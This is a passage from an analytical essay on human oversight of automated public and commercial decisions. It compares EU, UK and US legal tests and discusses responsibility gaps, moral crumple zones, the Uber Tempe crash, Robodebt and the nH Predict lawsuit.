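The benefits program probably falls under the first purpose. If the office introduces it before December 2027 and never significantly changes its design, the caseworker may not get the protections in Article 14 until August 2030. The GDPR applies in the meantime.

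### The caseworker under each test

The results below are likely readings, not settled law. They depend on the caseworker making the ordinary checks when the score informs her, hardly reading the forty proposals, and not opening the file before the midnight deadline. The California result is for a hypothetical case in which she does similar work for a business.

| Test | Score informs her | Two buttons, forty proposals | Midnight deadline |
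|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Human, unless the score plays a determining role | Probably automated, because her approval is a token gesture | Automated |
| Dutch guidance | Probably meaningful | Probably not meaningful, given the time limit and narrow choice | Not meaningful |
| UK Act | Probably meaningful involvement | Doubtful, especially as profiling drives the result | No meaningful involvement |
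| California | Human involvement | None, if she does not analyse the file | None |
| AI Act, Article 14 | She can disregard the score | She can reject, but may be unable to oversee effectively | She can stop it, if she has time and a working control |

Whether a decision counts as human could change from one file to the next. If the caseworker spends twenty minutes on the proposed decision for the warehouse worker and eight seconds on the next claimant's, the first decision may be human and the second automated, even though the caseworker used the same screen for both. The GDPR requires organisations to be able to show that they follow its basic principles. An office that records only "accept" or "reject" would struggle to show which kind of decision each claimant received.

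### Green's objection and alternative

Green thinks improving these tests would not solve the main problem. Most of the 41 texts assume that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, but Green reviews evidence that people often accept bad advice and override good advice. If so, requiring a person to be involved doesn't make a faulty system safe and may help get it approved.

Agencies can then defend an algorithm in two incompatible ways. Austria's employment service promoted its program for assessing job seekers as objective and precise, but when critics pointed to its limitations, the service called it a "second opinion" that staff had to review. Green also fears that blame will fall on frontline staff instead of the people who chose the system. A tool that is unjust when it works as intended would still be objectionable with perfect reviewers, and their presence might make it harder to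 challenge.

Green proposes "institutional oversight", in which an agency has to justify a high-stakes algorithm before using it. The agency would first check whether the use is unacceptable regardless of safeguards, as Green considers facial recognition by police to be. It would then consider how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
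|---|---|---|
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used where research shows a benefit |

If the agency wants people and the algorithm to work together, it must test the combination before introducing it, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use it. It must monitor the results afterwards. The public or an elected body must also approve the agency's written case. For local government, Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

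Under the proposal, the first question for the benefits office would become whether it should have bought the program, rather than whether the caseworker reviewed the suspension. If the office knows the program mistakes late wages for hidden income, Green would have it correct the program or stop using it, not rely on the caseworker to catch each mistake.

One objection is that Green reads the evidence too pessimistically. Green acknowledges that Allegheny's hotline workers corrected many faulty scores, and the Dane County judge spared some people needless bail by departing from a harsh recommendation. Later experiments have found designs that help people resist errors. This evidence counts against Green's general pessimism more than against the proposal, because Green accepts that oversight can improve and wants agencies to prove that theirs works.

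Another reply is that a council vote would not give the warehouse worker a hearing, which he may want even if the program is accurate. Article 22 gives people some chance to be heard after an automated decision, but Green rightly objects that such rights come late and put the burden on claimants, who may not know how to use them. This is a reason to hear the worker before the payment stops.

Institutional approval could become a formality too. Councillors with a long technical report and a full agenda are in much the same position as the caseworker with forty proposals, and they are less likely to see an individual mistake. A public vote might also give a bad program more legitimacy than a caseworker's click could. Laboratory tests may miss faults that appear only in use, such as the false zeros in Allegheny's database. Monitoring a program after adoption may therefore matter more than the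 vote to adopt it.

European regulators have since moved partly towards Green's view. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) says oversight is no "silver bullet" and cannot replace sound design. Under the checklist, an institution should not use a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm. It also recommends capping overseers' workload per shift, testing them with planted errors, having them practise without the system, and giving them the authority to halt it without fear of reprisal. However, the checklist is a voluntary self-assessment and does not require public approval.

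The EDPS's advice on frequent intervention is hard to reconcile with earlier guidance on the GDPR. According to Green, European and British regulators warned in that guidance that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the system too often. A 2 per cent rejection rate may suggest that an office's caseworkers are rubber-stamping proposals, and a 20 per cent rate that the office bought a bad program. Only rechecking the proposals could show whether either impression is right.

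## Who is held responsible when an assisted decision goes wrong

Suppose the office rechecks the warehouse worker's file in May and finds that he never hid any income, but he has already lost his flat. If he asks who is responsible, he may mean who caused the loss, who deserves blame, who has to compensate him or who owes him an explanation, and the answers can differ. A careful driver may injure a child who runs out from behind a van without deserving blame. A bakery may have to pay for an accident its delivery driver causes, even if the owner did nothing wrong. A hospital owes a family an explanation of an unexpected death even if every doctor acted well.

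The table applies these distinctions to the benefits office. Its legal row gives the usual position, which varies between countries.

| | Caseworker who approves each suspension | Caseworker who can only stop suspensions | Office | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Her click puts the suspension into effect | She fails to prevent it | It chose the program, the default and the workload | It built a program that misreads late wages |
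| Blame | Deserved if she had time to read the letter and didn't | Deserved if she had a fair chance to notice the file and ignored it | Deserved if it should have known that nobody could check the proposals | Deserved if it knew about the fault and kept quiet |
| Legal liability | Usually passes to her employer | Usually passes to her employer | The likeliest to pay | Depends on its contract and on product law |
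| Explanation | Why she accepted | Why she didn't step in, if she saw the file | Why the payment stopped and how to contest it | How the program scores claims |

Moving from approval to veto changes the caseworker's position the most, because her part in a bad decision becomes a failure to act rather than an act. People normally blame someone for failing to act only if she had a duty to step in and a fair chance to do so. A manager can create the duty by adding a line to the caseworker's job description, but the chance depends on time and information, which the office controls under both arrangements.

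### The responsibility-gap argument

Some philosophers think that for certain harms nobody deserves blame at all. Andreas Matthias (2004) made the case in *The Responsibility Gap*, which concerns machines that go on learning while people use them. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We can fairly hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if that person knows enough about its behaviour and can control it.
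2. A machine that learns in use comes to behave in ways that depend on its experience, and nobody chose those ways in detail.
3. Its makers and operators therefore cannot predict or control everything it does.
4. So when it does harm that they could not predict, we cannot fairly hold them responsible.
5. The machine is not a fit subject for blame either, so nobody is responsible.

In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) applied similar reasoning to weapons that choose their own targets. He argued that it would be unfair to blame the programmer, who may have warned that the weapon could choose badly, or the commander, who sends it out but does not control what it chooses. Blaming the weapon would be pointless, because it cannot suffer and so cannot be punished. Sparrow added the moral premise that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded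 that using such weapons is wrong.

The step from the third premise to the fourth is doubtful. A man who lets an aggressive dog roam the street can predict that it may bite someone, even if he can't predict whom. Similarly, if the fraud program proposes 200 suspensions a week and one in ten is mistaken, the office knows it will wrong about 20 people, though not which ones. The conference abstract *In the loop, out of sync* cites Köhler and colleagues, who argue that for this reason ordinary standards of negligence and recklessness cover the vast majority of supposed gaps. The second premise also fits many decision aids poorly. A fraud score with a fixed formula doesn't learn in use, so it makes the same mistake about late wages every month.

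Daniel Tigard (2021) goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. Tigard describes moral responsibility as a flexible process rather than a single search for someone or something to blame, which may fail. He thinks the ways people respond when something goes wrong, such as demanding explanations, expressing blame, imposing penalties and trying to change future behaviour, can adapt to include new technology. This is persuasive about the people around a machine, since an office can explain and correct its program even if no one there deserves blame. The argument is weaker when applied to the machine itself, because retraining the program may protect next year's claimants but would not satisfy a man who wants somebody to answer for his lost flat.

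Some decisions will still go wrong even though everyone took reasonable care. The employer's bank might have failed in a way no one had seen before. Then nobody deserves blame, but the office can still restore the money, pay compensation and explain what happened. That seems good enough for a housing payment. Sparrow's premise has more force when someone is killed, because compensation does much less to put things right.

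### When the nearest person takes the blame

Madeleine Elish (2019) worried that human operators take the blame when automated systems they barely control fail. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, she compared the operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. By absorbing the blame, the operator protects the technology and the company behind it.

Experiments suggest that ordinary observers judge in roughly this way. Participants in *In the loop, out of sync* read about an AI system that wrongly gave low priority to a hospital patient, who then died. They rated the responsibility of the AI, the nurse operating it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

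In the first experiment, 260 people gave the nurse similar ratings whether the system needed her authorisation or only allowed her to intervene. Taking her out of the loop changed her rating by more than 1.39 standard deviations, a very large effect, and changed the ratings of the IT staff and board by more than 0.73. These participants apparently cared whether the nurse could have prevented the death, but hardly cared whether the system needed her approval.

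The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the arrangement met the tracking and tracing conditions that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed. Participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible when the arrangement failed these conditions. This effect, which the researchers call pronounced, accounted for only about 2 to 3 per cent of the variation in ratings that the loop did not explain. The nurse's rating did not measurably change, even though she then had to work with a system that did not respond to the relevant reasons.

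That is close to Elish's pattern, though people may reasonably blame a board more without blaming a nurse less. The participants also judged one short story online, whereas a jury may hear weeks of evidence. Their ratings of blame don't establish who deserves it.

An investigator can resist the pattern by looking for causes in more places. Chiodo and colleagues sort the failures of human involvement into five groups: machine faults, workflow faults, interface faults, personal failings, and outside pressures such as unreasonable laws. An investigator who starts with the person named on the decision will find the personal failings first, and even those may have causes elsewhere. Chiodo and colleagues list fatigue and overload as failures of the person, but the caseworker is tired because someone assigned her forty proposals.

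### The safety driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel as the safety driver. She was "on the loop", meaning that the car drove unless she took over.

The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings on the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept reclassifying her and never correctly predicted her path. The software's designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the software calculated that a collision was imminent but delayed braking for one second, as engineers had programmed it to do because of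 false alarms. Uber had also switched off the car manufacturer's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

Vasquez had spent much of the trip looking down at her phone. The Board thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down, and it named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had assessed risks badly, supervised its drivers poorly and done too little about the complacency that automation produces. Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. It had cameras on its drivers, but managers rarely reviewed the recordings.

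In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled privately with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

Elish's idea fits this case only in part. Vasquez had a steering wheel, a brake and several seconds to react, which is far more control than the Patriot crews or the Lion Air pilots had, and she deserves some of the blame. But Uber had given one person the job of watching a car that usually drove well, and it could have predicted from Bainbridge's work that her attention would drift. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. A safety investigation explained what Uber had done, but it had no power to punish anyone.

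### Robodebt

For most of the mistakes in Australia's Robodebt scheme, there was no caseworker to blame. From 2015 to 2019, the government compared tax records with welfare records to find people who had been overpaid. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax records gave totals for longer periods, often a whole year. If the person did not supply their fortnightly earnings, the program divided the total evenly across the fortnights.

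Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and properly claimed benefits for the other half, when she had no work. Averaging her income over the year would make it look as if she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including when she was on benefits, and the program would calculate a debt she did not owe. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people.

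Before Robodebt, staff could ask an employer for missing details. The scheme passed that work to recipients, some of whom had to look for payslips several years old. In effect, recipients had to check the automated decisions themselves, with less information and less power than a caseworker.

Robodebt was predictable in Matthias's sense, because anyone could check its arithmetic by hand. The *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that income averaging did not fit the law. The proposal to Cabinet did not mention that new legislation was needed. The scheme continued even though frontline staff warned that the debts were wrong.

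Many people had contributed, which made it hard to say who was responsible for the whole. The commission referred individuals for possible prosecution or civil action in a sealed chapter. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. Compensation has come from public funds, including a further A$475 million that the government agreed to pay in 2025. Robodebt is good evidence for Tigard's side of the argument about responsibility gaps, because there were people to blame, even though it took a royal commission to find out what each of them had known.

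### A dispute over who denied the care

An American lawsuit about a program called nH Predict depends on whether doctors or software made decisions about coverage. UnitedHealth Group sells Medicare Advantage plans, a private alternative to the public health insurance for older Americans. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses nH Predict to estimate, among other things, how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke a leg and an ankle in 2022. The insurer later stopped covering his care.

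In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), patients and families allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors, set targets to keep stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length, and disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the predictions. They also allege that more than 90 per cent of denials are reversed on appeal, but that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal.

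The last two figures are weak evidence about the program. People tend to appeal the denials they have most reason to dispute, so the reversals don't establish the 90 per cent error rate that the plaintiffs infer from them. If 20 people appealed out of 10,000 and 18 of them won, we would still know almost nothing about the other 9,980 denials. The 0.2 per cent figure comes from a study of a different kind of insurance, the plans that Americans buy through the Affordable Care Act marketplaces.

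In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group denies the allegations about targets, discipline and reversals. Its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's account of the program. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, arrange patients' care, and those who review continuing stays use nH Predict to plan for discharge and to help set review dates. The company says they can approve care but only doctors can deny it, and that doctors do so without relying on nH Predict.

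The company says that coordinators set review dates by their own clinical judgment. Even if that is true, the program might affect when a patient's coverage ends. If a short prediction leads a coordinator to schedule a review on day 12 instead of day 20, a doctor can stop payment sooner.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed five of the seven claims in the case because federal Medicare law displaced them. Two contract claims survived because the insurer's documents said that clinical staff and physicians make the decisions. The court can compare what happened with what the company promised, without ruling on whether any denial was medically reasonable. An insurer that had promised less could be held responsible for less in this kind of lawsuit, although Medicare's own rules would still bind it.

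In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to hand over documents about whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions, how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the relevant staff, and what its internal AI review board had done (*Order*, 2026). The company did not have to produce the source code. The order mentions a Senate investigation that found the insurer's denial rate for this type of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That comparison cannot separate the effect of the program from the effect of handing reviews to naviHealth.

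On 1 September 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed the company to amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts (*Minute Entry*, 2026). The amendment concerned a filed-rate defence (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). Under the filed-rate rule, customers generally cannot sue over a price that a regulator has accepted, so the defence could defeat the claim that patients overpaid for their insurance. By 1 September, the court had not certified a class or decided whether nH Predict had denied anyone's care.

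### What each remedy would fix

If the organisation that uses an aid had to pay for the harm, whoever inside it made the mistake, the warehouse worker could get compensation without proving whether the caseworker, her manager or an engineer was at fault. The organisation also sets the workload and the default, so having to pay would give it a reason to change them. That reason is weaker for a government, because taxpayers pay, and the Robodebt settlements came years after the warnings. Liability also doesn't settle who deserves blame. Uber reached a settlement with Herzberg's relatives, but prosecutors charged only the driver.

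A record of what a person thought before seeing the aid's output would help establish what caused the decision. If naviHealth's coordinators had noted a review date before they looked at the prediction, the Minnesota court could see how often the prediction changed it. Such a record is more useful than asking people how responsible they felt, which can mislead. It would also ease the trade-off that Chiodo and colleagues describe between explaining a result and attributing it. But it works only if the person forms a view first. Vasquez had no decision to record, and the nearest equivalent would have been a camera that warned her when she looked away.

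A record of a caseworker's first opinion can also count against her. If she writes "wages probably late" and then accepts the recommended suspension, she has supplied evidence of her own mistake. Using it against her is fair only if she was free to stand by her first opinion.

Real authority to refuse is therefore the remedy for the moral crumple zone. Chiodo and colleagues cite Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight: the overseer must understand the system, have the self-control to act on their own judgment, have the power to intervene effectively and share the aims of the oversight. The statutory duties on oversight cover some of these conditions. If the office meets the conditions and the caseworker still ignores the letter, she deserves the blame. If it gives her forty proposals and a form to fill in for each refusal, most of the blame belongs to whoever set up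 the job, and passing it to her would be the blame-shifting that Green fears. Giving her proper authority is expensive, however, because cutting her load from forty proposals to ten would take about four times as many staff.

None of this gives the warehouse worker a say. A right to contest would oblige the office to explain its decision to him and let him correct its mistake. But a hearing may come too late to help him. The Minnesota judge accepted, on the facts alleged, that patients who went without care had suffered harm that later payment could not repair.

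Contesting a decision may also correct that one case without fixing the underlying fault. From 2017, members of an Australian tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaging alone could not establish a Robodebt debt. The department did not appeal, the rulings went unpublished, and the scheme continued for over two more years. The plaintiffs in Minnesota allege that the insurer issues a new denial whenever a patient wins an appeal, and pays the few claims that get near the end of the process, so that no case reaches a court. The judge, who had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true, excused the patients from finishing their appeals.

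A successful challenge should therefore lead to a search for others harmed by the same fault. If the warehouse worker proves that his wages came late, the office should restore his payment and then recheck every suspension based on one month of doubled deposits, including those of people who never complained.
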